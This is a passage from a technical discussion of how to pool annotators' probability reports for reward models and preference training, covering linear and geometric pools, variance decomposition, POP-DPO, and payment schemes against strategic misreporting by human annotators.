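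Reward models that output quantiles also allow a fourth rule, which averages the annotators' quantiles. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) explains that this gives a sharper distribution than linear pooling and keeps the shape of the individual distributions if they differ only in location and scale. In the rating example, it gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to ratings of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The variance is 0.35, compared with 0.45 for each annotator. Training one quantile model on everybody's ratings gives the quantiles of the linear pool, while training a model per annotator and averaging their outputs gives the much narrower distribution described here.

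Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, give two reasons for penalizing spread. One is statistical: when ratings vary a lot, a few of them give a poor estimate of the mean. This justifies a penalty proportional to the standard deviation, which shrinks as the number of raters grows. The other is aversion to outcomes that some users dislike, which remains however many people rate the response. For this, they use the entropic value

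$$V_\beta=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_k P(k)e^{-\beta k},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives low ratings more influence. With $\beta=1$, the rating example scores 1.68 under linear pooling, 1.71 under geometric pooling and 1.73 under multiplicative pooling. Both reasons concern the spread of people's actual ratings, so they call for the linear pool. The other rules would make the response look safer than the ratings justify.

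Zou and colleagues used human raters to compare choosing the response with the highest estimated mean against a more cautious rule, which shortlists responses whose entropic value is close to the best and picks the one with the least spread. The cautious rule raised the average human score from 7.56 to 8.08 overall, and from 7.62 to 8.34 on the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement. No rule could have beaten choosing the highest mean if the estimates had been exact, so apart from chance, the gain must come from avoiding responses whose means were overestimated. This supports the statistical reason more than the other.

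A penalty also needs a model that predicts spread well. Zhang and Çöltekin found that their models hardly distinguished moderate from high disagreement, and rarely predicted zero variance when annotators agreed. A penalty based on such predictions would be too small for the most divisive responses and too large for uncontroversial ones.

### Split opinions and unsure annotators

If two annotators both report (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), their linear pool is the same as in the rating example, even though these annotators agree completely and each is unsure.

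Changing the rule doesn't solve the problem, because under each of the three rules some pair of annotators who agree would produce the same distribution as the divided pair in the rating example. For instance, two annotators who both report (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) have the same geometric and multiplicative pools as the divided pair.

The variance of the linear pool can be separated into two parts, provided that the individual distributions are still available. If annotator $i$ has an expected rating $m_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$, and $m$ is the pooled mean, then

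$$\text{variance}=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}_{\text{within annotators}}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(m_i-m)^2}_{\text{between annotators}}.$$

| Reports | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating example | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Two reports of (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Twenty certain annotators, split 7–6–7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The divisive response | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

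The three cases with a total of 0.70 have identical linear pools. A developer might respond to the second case by giving annotators more time or clearer instructions, and to the third by training separate models for different groups of users.

Geometric pooling has no equally simple split, but the sum of the geometric averages before rescaling measures disagreement. In the rating example, this sum is 0.79. It would be 1 if the annotators agreed, however unsure they were. Rescaling discards this information, but a developer can store the sum with the pooled label to distinguish the divided pair from the agreeing one.

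### Data that separate the two parts

A single rating from each annotator isn't enough to separate disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator. If one person rates a response 1 and another rates it 3, they may have stable and opposite opinions, or both may be wavering. More annotators would give a better estimate of the total variance but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each source.

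The most direct solution is to ask each annotator for a distribution and train the model to predict both the average variance within annotators' distributions and the variance between their expected ratings. The within-annotator variance measures how unsure annotators say they are, which may differ from how much their ratings would vary if they rated the same item repeatedly. For example, someone who gives rating 1 a probability of 0.6 might choose it every time.

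Developers can measure how much a person's ratings vary by asking the same people to rate the same response again. Half the average squared difference between an annotator's two ratings estimates the variance within annotators, as long as people don't remember their first answer. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the variance between annotators.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected repeated judgments of this kind for pairs of responses. Annotators preferred the same response in both sessions in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If someone chooses A with probability $p$ each time, the two choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a single choice. If we treat the judgments as yes/no choices, a disagreement rate of 32% therefore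 implies an average variance within annotators of 0.16. The total variance is 0.25 when the overall vote on a pair is even, so at that rate nearly two-thirds of the apparent disagreement would come from annotators being inconsistent with themselves.

Developers can also train a model that takes the annotator's identity as an input and predicts a distribution for each person. This avoids the need for repeat ratings, but the model treats any variation it cannot explain as noise. If an annotator dislikes a feature that the model doesn't detect, their stable preference will look like inconsistency.

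The parts are easier to separate for AI judges, which can supply a probability for every rating. *Judging the Judges* weights each judge's expected rating by $1/(1+s_i^2)$. On the divisive response, this would give a mean of 1.78, between the linear and geometric results. But the judges' expected ratings would differ by 74% of the scale, and one of the paper's experiments discards any response with a gap above 30%, so the weighting wouldn't matter there.

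In a test on medical questions, a chatbot trained on the plain average of two judges scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge alone. Discarding the roughly 5% of responses with the most disagreement raised the score to 0.347. Confidence weighting without discarding, tested on a different pair of judges, gave a score of 0.330, slightly below the better single judge. The best configuration scored 0.364. In these experiments, using each judge's confidence helped only when combined with a rule for handling disagreement between judges.

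### Separating disagreement from the model's ignorance

A reward model may predict a wide distribution because it doesn't know how people would rate the response. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, adds this as a third part of the variance:

$$\text{variance}=\text{within annotators}+\text{between annotators}+\text{uncertainty about the mean}.$$

Only the last part shrinks as people supply more ratings. Lail's aim is to spend a limited budget for expert labels on items where the model lacks data, since more labels cannot remove genuine disagreement.

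The method treats an AI judge's predicted distribution as worth a certain number of human labels, called the trust, and adds the real labels to these imaginary ones. Suppose the judge predicts (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) with a trust of five labels, and nobody has rated the response yet. The variance is 0.70, of which 0.70/(5+1) ≈ 0.12 is due to ignorance and the other 0.58 to noise and disagreement. If 40 people then rate the response and their ratings match the prediction exactly, the part due to ignorance falls to 0.70/(45+1) ≈ 0.015. The predicted distribution does not change, so its spread alone cannot show where more labels would help.

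A regression on existing labels estimates the trust from features such as an item's similarity to labelled ones. It needs no repeat ratings, but it estimates only the sum of the variance within annotators and the variance between them. The experiments therefore test two parts instead of the theory's three.

In the first experiment, the judge was GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model. It read descriptions of 500 biased three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up. Up to ten actual rolls per die served as labels. Because the true probabilities were known, Lail could check the estimates of the judge's ignorance and of the die's randomness, which stood for disagreement. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. The randomness estimate had correlations of −0.12 and 0.45, respectively. The judge's stated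 confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when the description made its predictions almost exact.

The second experiment used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Lail revealed up to ten labels per pair, chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much total error the new labels removed:

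| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Widest predicted distribution, measured by entropy | 8.2 |

Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error than targeting wide distributions, which did no better than choosing at random. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well as targeting ignorance, because the regression treated nearly every prediction as worth about five labels, so the estimated ignorance depended mostly on the number of labels. Lail's planned main test used another version of the ignorance score, which removed 12.7, and its advantage over entropy was within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence against using the spread of a predicted distribution to decide where to collect labels, but it doesn't yet show that the regression adds anything to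 counting labels.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

If the predicted distribution is meant to show how a population would rate a response, the linear pool is the right target. The geometric pool assigns 0.38 to rating 2, which would be wrong for a population in which 30% choose that rating.

If the response has one correct grade and the annotators have the same evidence, Dietrich and List's argument supports geometric pooling. *Combining Predictive Distributions* extends, under certain conditions, the earlier result about averaging calibrated probabilities to whole distributions, so the linear pool is likely to be too wide for this purpose. A peak at 2 makes sense if each annotator has noticed a real problem with the other's favourite grade. It makes less sense if one of them misread the rubric, because the correct grade is then more likely to be at one end.

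Multiplicative pooling suits annotators who have separate evidence about the same grade. Suppose one checked the response's sources and found mistakes, while the other ran its code and found that it worked. The first has evidence against a 3 and the second has evidence against a 1, so the pooled distribution gives a 2 a higher probability than either annotator did. The developer must still correct for the base rate and avoid counting shared evidence twice.

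The main objection to this scheme is that real ratings mix the purposes. A helpfulness rating may depend on whether the facts are right, how the annotator interprets the rubric, what they like and how carefully they read. Even questions that sound factual have this problem. In Wang and colleagues' data, 24.2% of responses received both low and high ratings for correctness, almost the same as the 24.3% for helpfulness. Removing unreliable annotators is unlikely to be enough, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously between annotators, with no distinct unreliable group.

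Dietrich and List mention supra-Bayesian pooling, which could in principle handle such mixtures. It treats the annotators' reports as evidence for each possible grade, based on how probable those reports would be under that grade. But this requires a probability for every opinion profile under every grade, and Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find or agree on such a rich model.

It is more practical to ask annotators separately how likely a response is to be accurate and how they would rate it in each case. Suppose two annotators read the same source and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that a response is accurate. If it is accurate, the first would rate it 3 and the second 2. If not, both would rate it 1. If asked only for an overall rating, they would give ratings 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the linear pool would be (0.30, 0.25, 0.45). With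 separate answers, the developer can pool the probabilities of accuracy geometrically, which gives 0.75, and average the ratings for each case. The result is (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

The two results are similar until a fact-check shows that the response is accurate. One annotator would then rate it 3 and the other 2, so the correct distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which the separate answers give. Deleting rating 1 from the overall pool and rescaling gives rating 3 a probability of 0.64, because the update gives more weight to the annotator who expected the response to be accurate. That might be reasonable for a judgment of fact, but it also increases the influence of that annotator's taste.

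Separate questions take longer, and annotators may find it hard to say how they would rate a response if its facts were different. A developer who can ask only for an overall rating should at least store each annotator's report, because they can compute any of the pools from the reports later but can't recover the reports from a pool.

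## Pooling preference probabilities compared with pooling rewards

A developer who wants a single target from several people's preferences can either pool the probabilities those people report or estimate a reward function for each person and pool the rewards. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies both methods. In the first, each annotator divides probability among candidate answers according to how much they like each one. The developer pools these probabilities directly, without assuming that they come from a reward function.

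### Two families of rules

For $n$ annotators, the pooled probability of answer $a$ is

$$P(a)=c\,\big(P_1(a)^\alpha+\dots+P_n(a)^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha},$$

where the developer chooses the number $\alpha$ and $c$ rescales the result to sum to 1. At $\alpha=1$ this is linear pooling with equal weights. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes geometric pooling. At minus infinity it takes the smallest probability that anyone gave to each answer, and at infinity the largest. Applied to the two running examples, the family gives:

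| $\alpha$ | Probability of "accurate" | Ratings 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ (smallest) | 0.857 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.791 | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.767 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 |
| $\infty$ (largest) | 0.692 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |

A low $\alpha$ favours answers that nobody strongly objects to, and a high $\alpha$ favours answers that somebody likes a lot. Every rule in the family preserves unanimity, so the family excludes multiplicative pooling.

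The matching family for rewards is

$$R(a)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{e^{\alpha R_1(a)}+\dots+e^{\alpha R_n(a)}}{n},$$

which becomes the plain average at $\alpha=0$, the lowest reward at minus infinity and the highest at infinity. Park and colleagues recommend these rules because they satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, but positive values of $\alpha$ violate one of the six, the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours a more equal split of the same total. Suppose one answer gives two annotators rewards of 2 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. With $\alpha=1$, the first answer scores 1.43 and the second only 1.

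### Are the two families equivalent?

Park and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 connects the families through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two answers. An annotator with rewards $R_i$ chooses answer $a$ with probability

$$P_i(a)=\frac{e^{R_i(a)}}{Z_i},$$

where the normalizing constant $Z_i$ is the sum of $e^{R_i}$ over all the candidate answers. According to the theorem, pooling the probabilities gives the same result as pooling the rewards with the same $\alpha$ and then applying this formula, provided that the annotators' rewards share a common lower bound.

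A small example contradicts this. Let two annotators have rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 1) for two answers, which correspond to probabilities of 0.881 and 0.269 for the first answer. Both annotators have a lowest reward of 0. The two methods give the first answer these probabilities:

| $\alpha$ | Pool the probabilities | Pool the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.668 | 0.546 |
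| 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.693 |
| $\infty$ | 0.546 | 0.731 |

They agree only at $\alpha=0$, and elsewhere they move in opposite directions as $\alpha$ rises.

The normalizing constants explain the gap. Since $e^{R_i(a)}=Z_iP_i(a)$, pooling the rewards gives

$$P(a)=c\,\big(Z_1^\alpha P_1(a)^\alpha+\dots+Z_n^\alpha P_n(a)^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This is the probability pool with each annotator's weight multiplied by $Z_i^\alpha$. In the example, $Z_1$ is 8.39 and $Z_2$ is 3.72, so at $\alpha=1$ the first annotator gets 69% of the weight instead of half. At $\alpha=0$ the constants multiply every answer's score by the same factor, and the rescaling removes that factor.

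The theorem therefore holds for every profile at $\alpha=0$. For other values of $\alpha$, it holds if all annotators have the same normalizing constant and generally fails otherwise. In the version dated 30 April 2024, the proof in Appendix H.4 assumes equal constants on the grounds that the rewards share an upper bound, although the theorem is stated with a lower bound. Neither bound guarantees equal constants, and with three answers, even both together do not. For example, rewards of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) have the same minimum and maximum, but their constants are 9.39 and 15.78.

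A developer can make the constants equal by subtracting $\log Z_i$ from each annotator's rewards. The adjusted rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities, so the two methods then agree. But $Z_i$ depends on which answers are on the list, so adding an answer would change the adjusted rewards of all the others.

People's choices don't determine which constants are right either. Adding 5 to both of the second annotator's rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged, but at $\alpha=1$ it lowers the reward rule's result for the first answer from 0.693 to 0.278, so the rule now favours the second answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves more generally that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the annotators' rewards, plus a constant, ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. This excludes popular alternatives such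 as maximizing the reward of the worst-off group.

### Pairs and longer lists

The result of pooling probabilities can also depend on how many answers annotators see at once. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has an example with three equally common groups of users and summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
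| Reward for the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. But when users compare two summaries at a time, they prefer the medium one to each alternative with an average probability of 0.503, so a model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks it first.

Suppose the users instead give probabilities over all three summaries, following the Plackett-Luce model. The linear pool is then (0.39, 0.22, 0.39), which puts the medium summary last. Linear pooling thus reverses its ranking when the users judge the full list instead of pairs, even though their rewards stay the same. Geometric pooling gives (0.37, 0.26, 0.37) for the full list. It gives the medium summary a probability of 0.42 against the short one, whether the developer pools that comparison directly or derives it from the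 list.

### Pooling whole policies

The link between geometric pooling and averaged rewards extends to the tuned language model. Developers usually don't maximize reward alone, because the model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, training maximizes

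$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. The best policy, meaning the best set of response probabilities, is known exactly:

$$\pi(y)=c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Now suppose a developer finds the best policy $\pi_i$ for each annotator's reward $R_i$ and pools these policies geometrically, with weights that sum to 1. The result is

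$$c\,\pi_1(y)^{w_1}\cdots\pi_n(y)^{w_n}=c'\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(w_1R_1(y)+\dots+w_nR_n(y))/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards. The annotators' normalizing constants drop out again. The equality does require the same reference model and the same $\beta$ for everyone. If one annotator's policy used half the $\beta$, that annotator's rewards would count double.

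The choice of rule can matter a lot here. Suppose two annotators give three responses rewards of (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), the reference model assigns all three equal probability, and $\beta=1$. The best policy is then (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) for the first annotator and (0.01, 0.27, 0.72) for the second.

| Pool of the two policies | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
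|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| Geometric | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.58 | 2.45 |

The linear pool is the same as picking an annotator at random and answering with that person's policy, so each camp often gets its favourite response. The geometric pool mostly produces the response that both camps rate at 3. This is a reason, unrelated to shared evidence, to use geometric pooling for preferences. But it depends on treating the annotators' rewards as comparable, and rewards inferred from choices partly reflect how consistently a person chooses.

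Policies can also be pooled multiplicatively. If the developer treats the reference model as the shared prior, multiplies the policies and divides out the extra copies of the prior, the result is the best policy for the sum of the rewards. This is equivalent to using the average reward with a penalty $n$ times weaker, so a larger panel would move the model further from the reference even if all its members agreed.

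These results concern probabilities of complete responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Averaging several models' logits rescales the probabilities at every token, so it generally doesn't give the geometric pool of the models' probabilities for complete responses.

### Training on sampled answers

Park and colleagues' algorithm for probability reports is POP-DPO, short for "probabilistic opinion pooling DPO". DPO (direct preference optimization) uses $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ in place of a separate reward. For each question with two candidate answers, POP-DPO pools the annotators' probabilities with the chosen $\alpha$, samples one answer from the pooled distribution, and treats it as the winner in an ordinary DPO update.

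Let $q$ be the pool's probability for answer A, and $h$ the model's implied reward gap in A's favour. Averaged over the random draw of a winner, the loss is the cross-entropy of $\sigma(h)$ against the soft label $q$. The draw therefore adds noise without changing the target, and a developer could use $q$ directly. As with reward models, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of $q$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the log-odds of the average probability, and at $\alpha=0$ it is the average of the log-odds.

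If the reported probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, POP-DPO with $\alpha=0$ should therefore learn the best policy for the average reward. Learning this policy from hard labels is much more difficult. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* constructs a loss that yields this policy when every type of user judges every comparison, but the loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. The paper also proves that no loss of this kind can use the other comparisons and still yield the best policy.

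Agreement is informative because the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are the product of the individual odds. Take the earlier panel whose members prefer A with probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20. They all choose A 3.96% of the time and all choose B 0.64% of the time. The ratio is 6.2, and its logarithm is three times the average reward gap of 0.61. But using only unanimous votes discards more than 95% of the comparisons. If people can state their probabilities accurately, asking for them would give each person's log-odds on every comparison.

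Park and colleagues don't test this, since neither of their experiments collects probabilities from annotators or runs POP-DPO. In the first, they train separate and clustered reward models for the five most prolific annotators in a dataset of summaries, using 5,373 ordinary comparisons from each. In the second, they combine reward models for accuracy, coverage and coherence using five values of $\alpha$, and print sample summaries without scoring them. These three rewards represent qualities of a summary, not people with different preferences.

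*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) adapts the reward family to groups that keep their data private. It treats countries in an international opinion survey as groups and trains a small language model to predict how people will answer. Each group's own model computes a reward from how well the prediction matches that group's expected answers, and a central server combines the rewards. The server takes the plain average when the rewards are similar. Otherwise, it gives a larger $\alpha$ to groups whose answers the language model has predicted poorly so far.

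Srewa and colleagues report that this adaptive rule is consistently fairer than taking the minimum, maximum or average, with competitive accuracy. Their fairness index measures only how similar the groups' rewards are, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect score. The groups' values of $\alpha$ sum to 1, and for values that small the adaptive rule is close to a weighted average of the rewards, divided by the number of groups. The study compares ways of combining rewards and doesn't pool the groups' probabilities.

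*VPO* (2024) uses a loss closer to POP-DPO's. It trains on a target probability estimated from the number of votes for each response, so a narrow majority gives a softer label than a large one. In one test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the vote-based version of DPO beat a model fine-tuned only on example responses in 57.05% of comparisons, against 55.92% for ordinary DPO. This modestly supports soft labels, but the method starts from vote counts and doesn't compare values of $\alpha$.

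### A different geometric average

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) sounds like a test of geometric pooling, but it averages something else. Its starting point is a single soft label $q$, the probability that response A is better than response B. In place of the model's probability for the winning response, the method uses

$$\pi(A)^q\,\pi(B)^{1-q},$$

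and it swaps the exponents for the losing response. These are one model's probabilities for two responses, not several annotators' probabilities for one response. Any pooling of opinions has already happened by the time $q$ exists. If $q$ is a vote share, that pooling was linear.

The exponents simplify to a single factor in the loss, which becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)h\big).$$

With $q=0.5$ the comparison has no effect on training, and with $q=1$ the geometric loss is ordinary DPO. For any $q$ above one half, the geometric loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ grows, whereas the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's preference probability equals $q$. If $q=0.7$ and the model already gives A a preference probability of 0.7, cross-entropy leaves the gap unchanged, but the geometric loss still widens it. The geometric loss therefore uses the soft label to set how much the comparison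 counts, rather than as a target to match.

The experiments compare this method with ordinary DPO on hard labels and with conservative DPO, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as POP-DPO's average. The table shows how often each tuned model's response beat one from a reference system.

| Task and opponent | Hard labels | Cross-entropy | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, against PaLM 2-L | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
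| Helpful replies, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless replies, against PaLM 2-L | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans, against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

The cross-entropy version did especially badly on the plans, where many soft labels were only moderately confident. Yet it was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the labeller preferred. The paper's explanation is that matching preference probabilities and writing good text are different goals. If the training data contain many mediocre responses, a model that matches the probabilities accurately may still assign the highest probability to a mediocre response, and it will output that response if it always picks the most likely text.

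This is a warning for POP-DPO, since training on perfectly pooled labels might still produce a worse chatbot. It is not evidence against linear pooling of people's opinions, because PaLM 2-L produced all the labels from its own confidence, so they contain no disagreement between people. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L also judged the results. The best $\beta$ also differs between losses. For cross-entropy, the gap in log-probability between two responses, relative to the reference model, is the label's log-odds divided by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ would widen the gap and might have recovered some of the lost performance.

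### Strategic reports

Pooling stated preferences gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. In Park and colleagues' example, one annotator gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, and everybody else gives it 0.2. The pooling rule, $\alpha=-\infty$, takes the smallest probability for each answer and then normalizes. The minima are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled probability of the first answer is 1/3. If the first annotator reports 13/15 instead, the minima become 0.2 and 2/15, and the pooled probability rises to 0.6, which is that annotator's true preference.

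The trick works however many other annotators there are, because nine people who report 0.2 have the same minimum as one. Other rules make it harder. With nine honest annotators at 0.2, the tenth faces these options:

| Rule | Pool after an honest 0.6 | Report that moves the pool to 0.6 | Pool after a report of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.333 | 0.867 | 0.952 |
| Geometric | 0.230 | Above 0.9999999 | 0.313 |
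| Linear | 0.240 | None | 0.279 |

A cap on extreme reports would therefore protect geometric pooling fairly well in a panel of ten, but would do little to protect the minimum rule.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge annotators for their influence. They assume that an annotator with true opinion $p_i$ suffers a loss of $d(p_i,P)$ from the pool $P$, where $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The rule chooses the $P$ with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Annotator $i$ then pays

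$$\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,P)-\min_Q\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,Q),$$

which is the extra loss that their report imposes on the others. This is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory.

Each annotator does best by reporting honestly under this scheme because the payment makes them bear the whole group's loss. Their own loss plus the first sum is the total distance from the pool to their true opinion and to everyone else's reports. The second term doesn't depend on their report. When they report honestly, the rule chooses the pool that minimizes this total.

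Suppose two annotators have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, with linear pooling and $d(P_i,P)=D(P_i\,\|\,P)$. If the first reports honestly, the pool is 0.4, and that annotator loses 0.081 from the pool and pays 0.092, for a total of 0.173. Reporting 1 instead would move the pool to 0.6 and remove the loss from the pool, but it would raise the payment to 0.335.

The distance has to match the pooling rule, but Park and colleagues reverse its arguments in the geometric case. They pair $\alpha=0$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which by their definitions is $D(P_i\,\|\,P)$. Minimizing that divergence gives the linear pool, as with the training losses, whereas geometric pooling requires $D(P\,\|\,P_i)$.

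Using the wrong direction would bring back the incentive to misreport. Suppose the developer pools the same two opinions geometrically but sets payments with $D(P_i\,\|\,P)$. An honest report gives a pool of 0.38, but the first annotator's total cost is lowest when the pool is 0.4. The annotator can move the pool to 0.4 by reporting 0.64 instead of 0.6. Swapping the two distributions in the formula removes this incentive.

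Whoever runs the scheme must also know how much the outcome matters to annotators in money. If the first annotator in the linear example cared ten times as much, honesty would cost 0.90 in total, while the false report would still cost 0.335. Park and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the charges as a tax, or that companies could build them into annotators' pay. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider such payments often impractical. They also assume annotators care about how the final model behaves, which seems more realistic than caring about the distance between two probability distributions.

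Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method uses no payments and annotators can never gain by misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward for $k$ annotators. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, under which such a method must either follow one person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. With methods that do maximize average reward, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

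Their compromise estimates a set of reward parameters for each annotator and takes the median of each parameter, with an allowance for estimation error. It is approximately proof against misreporting if the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour separately. In Park and colleagues' example, taking a plain median of the probabilities would also stop the manipulation. With at least three annotators, the median stays at 0.2 whether the first annotator reports 0.6 or 13/15. But it would stay at 0.2 even if the first annotator had an excellent reason for preferring the first answer.
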